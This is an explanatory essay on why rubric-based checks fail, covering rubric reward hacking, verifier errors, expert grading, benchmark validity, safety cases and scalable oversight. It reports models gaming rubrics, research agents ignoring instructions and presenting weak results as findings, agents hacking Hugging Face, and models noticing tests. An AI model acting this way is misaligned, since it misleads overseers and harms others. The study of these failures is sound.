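A traveller can come home exhausted from a trip that met all four criteria for a restful holiday. Rechecking each verdict would show whether the verifier made a mistake, but it would not reveal the other possible causes. The list may lack a criterion that mattered, the parts of the trip may work badly together, or an assumption behind the list may no longer be true. An assistant that searches hard for high-scoring trips can make any of these faults more common.

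### Five causes and how to tell them apart

Suppose the itinerary includes a guided tour at seven o'clock every morning. The assistant was right about the cost, flights, room and cancellation terms, but no criterion covers free time. If a second check confirms every verdict and the traveller's complaint matches nothing on the list, that suggests a criterion is missing.

A different kind of failure occurs when the verifier makes a mistake. The program finds the words "free cancellation" in the hotel's terms and passes the criterion, but the offer ends 24 hours after booking, and the traveller spends a month worrying about her money. A more careful check of the same criterion would have failed the hotel.

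Parts can also interact. A direct flight that lands at 23:40 may be fine, and so may a quiet country hotel that locks its doors at 22:00, but a traveller who books both will be locked out on her first night. Changing either the flight or the hotel would fix the trip, which shows that the problem is the combination. Chen and colleagues define the criteria of a rubric as mutually independent units, so such a rubric can easily miss a fault that belongs to neither part alone. The designer could add a criterion for this pair, but a list of *n* criteria has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for 4 criteria and 435 for 30.

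A domain assumption can stop being true. The traveller has had three restful holidays with the same list, which works only if she sleeps well in a quiet room. This year she is bringing a baby, and a quiet room is no longer enough. The verdicts are as accurate as before, but the holiday passes every check and still isn't restful.

The last cause is optimisation, which can make failures from any of the other four causes more frequent. Suppose the booking site rates every new hotel as quiet until guests complain. Of 100 hotels that pass the criteria, two are noisy, and both are among the five cheapest because they have just opened. An assistant that picks at random from all 100 chooses a noisy hotel 2% of the time. One that picks at random from the five cheapest does so 40% of the time, although the ratings are the same. Evidence for this cause would be that passing trips chosen by the assistant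 fail more often than passing trips picked at random, or that their failure rate rises during training. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score while getting further from the goal the score was meant to stand for.

### Separating the verifier's mistakes from the rubric's flaws

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two of these causes by using a panel of three stronger judges, all language models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 scientific ones, each question with its own weighted rubric. In each subject, they used a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, for one run and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, for another. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority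 on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both subjects.

The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the training verifier, so any gap between the scores came from the verdicts. It also compared answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric. If strong judges prefer the trained model when they use the rubric and the original model when they don't, the verifier's mistakes cannot explain the difference, and the rubric is probably at fault.

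For the first comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits four equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject one of them, the rate is 25%. The measure is conservative because a criterion does not count as exploited if even one judge accepts it.

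With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel rejected most of what the model appeared to be learning. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so a somewhat larger model did not solve the problem.

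Scores on HealthBench followed the same pattern. The medical model started at 0.214. With the weak verifier it reached 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

### How verifiers go wrong, and when to stop training

The researchers had language models sort 53,447 of the verifiers' mistakes into three kinds:

- In 36%, the criterion required several things and the answer provided only some of them. For example, a criterion might ask for advice to see a doctor and the reason for it, and the verifier would accept the advice alone.
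- In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but did not make the specific claim.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that rubric writers can help both kinds of verifier, for instance by splitting a criterion with two requirements into two.

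Running the panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and then calculated how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the model gives each token an average probability of about 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. As the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them, the gap moves towards zero. In every run it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops shrinking. But the gap measures how well the model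 has learned the rubric, so a developer can't use it to detect a bad rubric.

### Better scores on the rubric, worse answers

The second comparison gave a less encouraging result. Even after medical training with the strong verifier, judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of questions. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8%. The judges without the rubric also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

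| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points while overall quality fell by 1.02. The rubrics likely explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% went to criteria about what an answer should avoid, such as false statements. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer far more easily than all the ways it might mislead. After training, the model met 42.5% of the "contain" criteria, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the "avoid" criteria, down from 51.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims.

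As Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, this explanation rests on correlations, because they did not retrain the model on rubrics with a different balance. Their comparison also cannot separate the effect of the rubrics' content from the effect of the weighted sum that turned the verdicts into a reward. A weighted sum can do similar damage by itself, because passing some criteria can make up for failing others.

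The judges without the rubric also had some criteria. They scored five named qualities, including conciseness, before giving an overall score. They also had instructions to rate a shorter, accurate answer above one with many items and several errors. This is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's style.

The conflict was milder on HealthBench, whose criteria give more weight to what an answer should avoid. Overall quality fell by 0.24 points, and judges without the rubric preferred the original model on about 57% of the questions where most of the panel picked a winner.

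The whole study relies on language models as judges. When medical and scientific experts marked a separate set of answers, the panel's members matched them with F1 scores of 79 to 81. The strong verifier scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The gap between the two verifiers is therefore smaller when measured against experts than against the panel. The researchers also used models that were small by current standards and trained each version only once. The growing gap appeared in both subjects and at three model sizes, which is strong evidence that a weak verifier can mislead training, but the size of the loss in overall quality is less certain.

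### Completed engineering and rejected papers

Parts can also succeed while the whole fails when nobody is training on a rubric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for experiments. Unlike the agents in PaperBench, these agents had to decide which experiments would answer the question. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

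The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the original authors. They then rejected their own hypotheses using small data sets they had put together by hand or generated artificially, and presented these weak negative results as findings. The reviewers complained that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

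Of the five causes, this looks like a missing criterion combined with an interaction. Checking that the experiment runs doesn't show whether it can settle the question, and a clearly written conclusion may still not fit the data. The agents also ignored explicit instructions, including the limit on the paper's length, so not every stated part passed.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never accepted one. The reviews raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A correct verdict on the whole was not enough, because the agents did not know how to act on it.

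Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same failures. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to one model, though the repeat does not show how later models would do.

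A measurable sub-goal can also improve much more than the goal above it. Suppose a software company gives its programmers AI tools, and they write twice as much code but make only 25% more releases. They are then writing 1.6 times as much code per release (2 / 1.25).

One possible explanation is that a domain assumption is no longer true. When writing code was the slowest step, a team that wrote more code could expect to release more software. Once AI speeds up that step, reviewing, testing or deciding what to build may limit the team. The totals alone do not establish this, since each release might also be larger. To find out, someone would have to follow pieces of work from the first line of code to the release and see where they wait.

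### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure, applies only when the measure is a proxy for the goal. A traveller whose target is to spend at most 2,000 euros can still measure her spending well, because the measure and the goal are the same thing.

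Even then, a poor measure can be disappointing without doing harm. Suppose an itinerary's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that both are normally distributed and independent. For an itinerary that scores *s* points above average:

expected quality above average = *s* × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, an itinerary that scores 10 points above average is only 5 points better on average, but the itinerary with the highest score is still the best choice. Optimisation makes things worse only if, beyond some point, the actions that raise the score also lower the quality. In the medical rubrics, adding one more disease to an answer can earn a point while making the advice the patient needs harder to find.

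When both effects are present, true quality rises, peaks and then falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in 2023 for reward models, which are programs that learn to predict what people prefer. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the judge and tested it every 20 steps on a separate set of questions. Each time, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored its answers using the rubrics.

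On the medical questions, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A difference in strictness alone would not explain this, because the two scores would then differ but keep moving in the same direction. The stronger judge could still be wrong in a way that changes as the answers change, for example if it penalized a style the model picked up in training.

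### Hiding some of the criteria

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. If a model learns that a bulleted summary satisfies "the answer is well organised", it earns that credit on every question with a similar criterion, whatever the summary contains. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step so that the model cannot rely on any single one. Because training compares the rewards for different answers to the same question, those answers are all scored on the same shortened list, while testing always uses the full list.

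The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with no criteria left out and with about half left out:

| Subject | Criteria left out | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Rubric Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the average score late in training was 7 points higher with dropout than without it, but still 10 points below the best score without dropout. A developer who could run the stronger judge regularly would gain more by stopping training at the peak. Dropout is more useful to someone who cannot see where the peak is, since it requires almost no extra resources. Leaving out about 60% of the medical criteria gave a lower score than leaving out none, perhaps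 because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward a numbered list and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%. In the experiments, grouping added 0.8 to 2.8 points, though most comparisons used a single run of each version.

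### Asking for evidence in the answer

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) focus on one kind of verifier error, which they call vacuous credit. It occurs when the judge passes a criterion even though the answer lacks what the criterion requires. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

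To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion. When judging the edited answers, GPT-4o mini still passed 82.0% of the criteria it had passed before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general remarks instead, the pass rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the pass rates more than deleting general remarks did, but much less than it should have. GPT-5.5 may not have removed all the required content, so these figures are not exact error rates.

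In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.1, so a generous overall impression cannot make up for missing content. Between stages of training, the method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails and rewrites ambiguous ones. For instance, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method keeps a new wording only if it improves agreement with a separate panel of judges and does not change the original requirement.

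The most useful test is PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers of yes, no or maybe. MetaRubric beat ordinary training with a fixed judge by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points on three small models. But its lead over the best of three other training methods was only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Fan and Yoon ran each version once, so chance could account for leads that small.

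A fresh model trained using only the final, improved rubric scored 9.0 for accuracy on hard HealthBench questions, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary training. A rubric that corrects a model's mistakes late in training may not suit a model that is just starting, or most of the benefit may come from other parts of the method.

### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor looks for missing and vague criteria before any training starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of an answer which correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital gives this answer full marks. To find such gaps, the method repeats the following steps:

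1. An attacker, which is a language model, writes an answer that should pass every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The verifier checks that the answer really does pass every criterion.
3. A separate judge checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
4. A repair agent revises the rubric.
5. The verifier checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision has kept the valid criteria.

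The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. For the restful holiday, the attacker might propose the trip with a tour at seven every morning, which would lead to a criterion about free time.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. Accuracy in picking the better answer was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt, 74.0% for the strongest rival method, and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer. A concrete bad answer is apparently more useful than a description of defects, since the other agents can check whether it passes the rubric and whether it is bad. The rubrics hardly grew, from an average of 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one group of tests, so the improvement did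 not come from making them longer.

Three small models trained with these rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also did well on measures that correct for length and style. Yang and colleagues describe this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, but they did not track whether the rubric score diverged from true quality during training. The method also depends on a model that can recognise a bad answer, and the attacker may miss weaknesses that would emerge over thousands of training steps.

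Together, the three methods address optimisation, mistaken verdicts and missing criteria. RubricArmor might also find some interactions, because its judge considers the whole answer. None of them checks whether a domain assumption is still true. That would require evidence from outside the answer, such as whether the traveller slept.

### Christiano's argument about easily measured goals

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that the gap between measurable goals and what people really want could eventually shape the whole of society. One of his contrasts is between persuading someone and helping them to work out what is true. An agent can learn to persuade by trying many approaches and seeing which succeed, but there is no similarly quick signal that it has helped someone to find the truth. The argument can be set out as follows:

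1. Trial and error is a powerful way to achieve goals that people can measure easily and soon.
2. It does not work directly for other goals, which require people to understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well.
3. Machine learning will make trial and error far more powerful, so the gap between the two kinds of goal will widen.
4. People will use measurable stand-ins for the goals they care about, and strong optimisation will pull these away from the goals.
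5. People will correct the stand-ins for a time, but the task will become too complex for them, and they will hand it over to systems that also pursue something easy to measure.
6. Therefore, easily measured goals will increasingly determine the future, and human intentions will matter less.

The second premise allows for stand-ins, and they often help. The medical model trained with the strong verifier improved its HealthBench score by about half, and in other experiments rubrics produced writing that was preferred by judges who had no list. Christiano can accept these successes because he is concerned with what happens as optimisation becomes stronger. The experiments on small models support him to the extent that quality rose and then fell within a single training run.

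One objection to the third premise is that AI can also help people understand. Language models without a rubric detected that the medical answers had become worse, and AI reviewers identified the agents' research papers as weak. If such criticism improves as fast as optimisation, the gap need not widen. The rejected papers show that a gap between engineering and research judgement existed in mid-2026, but a single observation cannot show whether it is growing. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with later models, which would provide better evidence.

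The fourth premise is best read as a claim about degree. With the strong verifier, the exploitation rate stayed roughly level, and in science overall quality fell by about 0.3 points on the 7-point scale, compared with 1.65 with the weak verifier. A better stand-in can therefore reduce the damage considerably. It is unknown whether this would hold under much stronger optimisation, since none of the models trained in these experiments was anywhere near the most capable ones.

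Much of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Its critics can point out that people have noticed these failures, are already repairing them, and can also stop training, change the criteria or refuse to rely on a score. A defender can reply that language models do much of the repair work, since they attack the rubrics, rewrite the criteria and judge whether the result is better. Researchers still design the methods and some of the tests have known answers, so this is not yet the loss of control that Christiano describes. But human judgement is hard to scale up. The people who rejected the two research papers had spent months on the same questions, and reviews that thorough take days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

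## Checking an abstract goal by other means than its parts

To check whether an itinerary will be restful by means other than the four criteria, a traveller can ask a friend who has taken a similar trip, or see how she feels when she gets home. Such evidence is most useful when it is independent, meaning that whatever makes the criteria misleading does not also mislead the friend.

Suppose half of all itineraries are restful, and restful ones pass the criteria three times as often as the rest. A pass then raises the odds that an itinerary is restful from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If the friend also approves restful trips three times as often as others, and her mistakes are unrelated to those of the criteria, her approval raises the odds to 9:1, or 90%. If she only looks up the same four facts, her approval leaves the probability at 75%.

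### Experts who compare whole pieces of work

An expert can judge finished work as a whole, without a list of criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tasks that OpenAI built to compare AI models with human professionals in this way. The 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each one requires a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

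For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, its source files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the pieces and explained their choices. They ranked the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the comparison, as good as or better than the human professional's 47.6% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study, so that score is out of date, but the results also show how much experts agree with one another.

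To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if she preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores *H₁* and *H₂*:

agreement = 1 − |*H₁* − *H₂*|

A pair of experts gets 0 if they pick different winners and half credit if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Average agreement was 70.8%. Picking winners by coin toss would give 50%, and choosing at random among all three verdicts would give about 56%. The travel experts who compared itineraries for Trip.com agreed about as often as these experts.

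One expert's judgment is weak evidence. Combining many experts' judgments can still give a reliable ranking if their disagreements are random, but some disagreements may reflect different priorities. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Experts who cared more about accuracy might have ranked the two models differently.

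Experts who look at the whole can notice a problem that no criterion covers, or two parts that don't fit together. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, judges working without a rubric did this when they rated the trained model's medical answers as worse overall. But comparing two pieces shows only which is better, and both may be poor.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad a loss was, because it counts every loss the same. Patwardhan and colleagues had further experts look at tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. The most common rating was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as giving the wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

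The method depends on the experts being able to see what matters in the work itself and not knowing who produced it. In GDPval, they may have been able to guess, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The main drawback of expert grading is the time it takes. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so 220 tasks require 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. If experts made each comparison separately, grading one model would take one person about a year of full-time work.

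Checking also reduces the time saved by using an agent. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professionals. If an expert reviews each result and redoes the unsatisfactory ones, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as doing the work without AI.

A language model can replace the experts at much lower cost. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, only about 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. However, the grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often when grading work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models often favour their own answers.

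*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also uses a language model to judge GDPval tasks. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is not told which piece of work is the AI system's, but it is given the task's rubric, so its verdict is less independent of the criteria than that of someone who has never seen them. Three judge models from different companies gave the same verdict on 72.3% to 77.2% of pairs, which shows that the models are fairly consistent with each other but not that experts would agree with them.

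### Waiting for the outcome

The traveller's report after her holiday can cover things that no judge of an itinerary can see, such as whether the baby slept.

Outcomes can also test the list of criteria. If 40% of travellers come home tired from trips that passed all four, the criteria are not sufficient for a restful holiday. If travellers whose flights involved a change come home just as rested as the others, a direct flight is probably not necessary. (The second comparison can mislead, because people who accept a change of flights may be easier to please.)

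It is harder to tell what caused an outcome, because good weather can also leave a traveller rested. A travel company can deal with this by randomly assigning travellers to the old or new version of its assistant.

Small improvements require a lot of travellers. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares who come home rested in the two groups, the number needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

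The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a rise in the share from 60% to 65% with the new assistant, the company needs about 1,470 travellers in each group, compared with about 350 for a rise to 70%.

Many travellers will not reply. Suppose the company writes to 1,000 people, 200 answer, and 160 of them say they feel rested. That is 80% of the replies, but the true share of all 1,000 could be anything from 16%, if none of those who didn't reply came home rested, to 96%, if all of them did. Even if everyone replied, the answers would be only a sign of rest, since people may say an expensive holiday was restful because they want it to have been.

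The company may also have replaced the assistant by the time it learns how well the assistant worked. Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval partly to avoid this kind of delay. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so figures such as economic growth show a technology's effects late. Comparing finished work gives an earlier answer, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have used the work or what would have happened if they had.

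### Testing whether a score measures the goal

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a test of a construct, such as a personality trait, by whether its scores behave as a theory of the construct predicts. The theory should state what the construct correlates with, what changes it and what it is unrelated to. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory is wrong. No single result validates the test, so confidence in it has to build up over many predictions.

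Suppose the travel company turns the four criteria into a restfulness score. It should rise and fall with other signs of rest (convergent validity) and be largely unrelated to things that are not rest (discriminant validity). Imagine that the company finds these correlations over 5,000 trips:

| The score's correlation with | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers' reports of feeling rested | High | 0.30 |
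| Hours of sleep recorded by travellers' watches | High | 0.25 |
| Price of the hotel | Low | 0.80 |

These results would suggest that the score mostly measures how expensive the hotel is. The company could discover this without a direct test of restfulness.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well benchmarks for language models measure what they are meant to measure. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for testing what models can do. The paper describes a benchmark as using a task and a metric to represent a phenomenon. For example, GSM8K represents mathematical reasoning (the phenomenon) with school-level word problems (the task) and counts the answers that match exactly (the metric).

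They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Their main findings on validity were:

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
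| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for a similar phenomenon | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered contested terms, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

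Some of these weaknesses are easy to overlook. A benchmark may borrow problems from a no-calculator exam, whose examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score then does not show that a model can handle larger numbers. GSM8K has a similar problem because it tests reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Models also do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they have seen the old ones. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but a less clearly valid measure of logical reasoning.

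They recommend eight practices, including defining the phenomenon, measuring its components separately, testing for other skills that affect the score, and analysing the errors. For instance, if a model's mistakes on a reasoning test are mostly failures to follow the required format, the test is partly measuring the ability to follow a format.

The review relies on judgement. Most papers had one main reviewer, and on 46 papers that two people reviewed, the average agreement after correcting for chance was 0.524, where 1 is perfect. For a question with two possible answers, this corresponds to giving the same answer 76% of the time. The sample also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and anything after 2024. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to 56 AI benchmarks.

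Validating a measure requires other measures that do not share its faults. If two judges both favor long answers, their scores will agree even when the answers are poor. It is especially hard to show that a test of language models measures only one ability, because more capable models tend to do better at most things. A test of reasoning may therefore correlate with a test of factual knowledge even if the two abilities are distinct.

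The result also applies only to conditions like those of the original comparison. If the company trains an assistant on the restfulness score, it has to repeat the comparison on that assistant's trips.

### Arguing that a system is safe

Engineers in safety-critical industries write a safety case for a dangerous system, because waiting for outcomes is a poor way to find out whether it is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

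A safety case breaks a claim into sub-claims and supports each with evidence. Suppose a company wants to train AI agents that can write and run code. A short, invented safety case might have three levels:

- **Claim:** the training run will not damage any computer outside the company.
  - **Sub-claim A:** the agents cannot reach the internet.
    - **Evidence:** other AI models made 300 attempts to break out of the training environment, and all failed.
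  - **Sub-claim B:** if an agent does reach the internet, staff will stop the run before it causes damage.
    - **Evidence:** in 100 drills, the monitoring software raised the alarm 98 times, and staff then stopped the run within five minutes.

This looks like any other goal hierarchy, but the writers also have to justify each step upwards, such as the step from the 300 failed attempts to sub-claim A. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, all 300 would fail about 74% of the time. But if the agents made 1,000 attempts during training, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. The 300 failures are therefore compatible with an escape being more likely than not, so the writers need a further argument, perhaps that the agents will rarely try to escape.

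The writers need a separate argument that the two sub-claims together establish the claim. They might argue that an agent can damage outside computers only through the internet. A reviewer could object that an employee might copy a program written by an agent onto a laptop and run it there. The claim would then be false even though both sub-claims were true. The writers could add a sub-claim about code that leaves the training environment, or explain why the risk is too small to matter.

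In KAOS, a proof would connect the sub-claims to the claim, while in a safety case people have to decide whether the argument is good enough. A checklist could contain the same two sub-claims, but if it didn't include a written reason for thinking they were sufficient, the reviewer would have found it harder to spot the laptop.

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed safety cases for its own training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new and complex behaviour can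 emerge at each level of capability.

The guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard: training that does not reward misbehaviour, containment of the agents, and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. One safeguard is for developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since good behaviour in a recognised test may not continue afterwards.

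*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜淑情 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review should work. A colleague who did not write the safety case looks for gaps in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the argument is valid. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

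The dissenting report is probably the most useful of these steps, because a team that wants to start training has little reason to look for the laptop. But the dissenter and the leaders with a veto also work for OpenAI, which earns money from new models. The check's independence therefore depends largely on the auditors and on whether their objections can stop a run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development. OpenAI writes that the attack on Hugging Face showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing (keeping the agents in a closed environment) alone. In the invented example, relying on sandboxing alone would mean relying on sub-claim A without B. OpenAI also accepts that the new requirements slow down its releases.

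A safety case shows where evidence is missing and gives other people something specific to dispute. It produces no evidence, however, and a persuasive argument can still rest on a sub-claim that nobody questioned.

### Helping people judge work that is too large to inspect

All these methods rely at some point on a person who can understand the work. Understanding it becomes difficult when an agent writes a million lines of code or a survey of 2,000 studies. Some researchers have therefore proposed using AI systems to help people judge such work.

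Jan Leike and colleagues put forward one such proposal, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Ordinary reward modelling uses a reward model's predictions of a user's judgements to train one agent. The recursive version trains a series of agents:

1. The user judges the work of agent *A₁* without help, and the developers train *A₁* on these judgements.
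2. *A₁* helps the user to judge the work of *A₂*, which does a harder or more general task.
3. In general, agent *Aₖ₋₁* helps the user to judge the work of *Aₖ*.

For the survey of 2,000 studies, *A₁* might check whether a quoted passage supports a statement, which the user can easily verify. *A₂* might summarise individual studies, and *A₁* would help the user check the quotations. *A₃* would write the survey, and *A₂* would help the user judge it.

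The proposal assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. GDPval offers some support for this. Professionals took an average of nine and a half hours to do each of its 220 graded tasks, while each comparison took experts a little over an hour. However, the experts disagreed too often for a single judgement to be reliable. Mistakes can also pass from one agent to the next. If *A₁* overlooks misleading quotations, the user may reward *A₂* for summaries that depend on them.

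Debate is another proposal, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues made in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and the training rewards the winner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. One AI system writes the code and the other looks for faults:

1. The critic claims that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input.
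2. The coder goes through the function step by step to show that the result is right.
3. The critic disputes one step, which uses a function from a software library.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the company uses a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to check which version the company uses. Each reply narrows the dispute, so the judge can settle a question about a large piece of work by inspecting a small part of it. If an argument has 1,024 steps and the critic can always say which half contains the mistake, ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single step.

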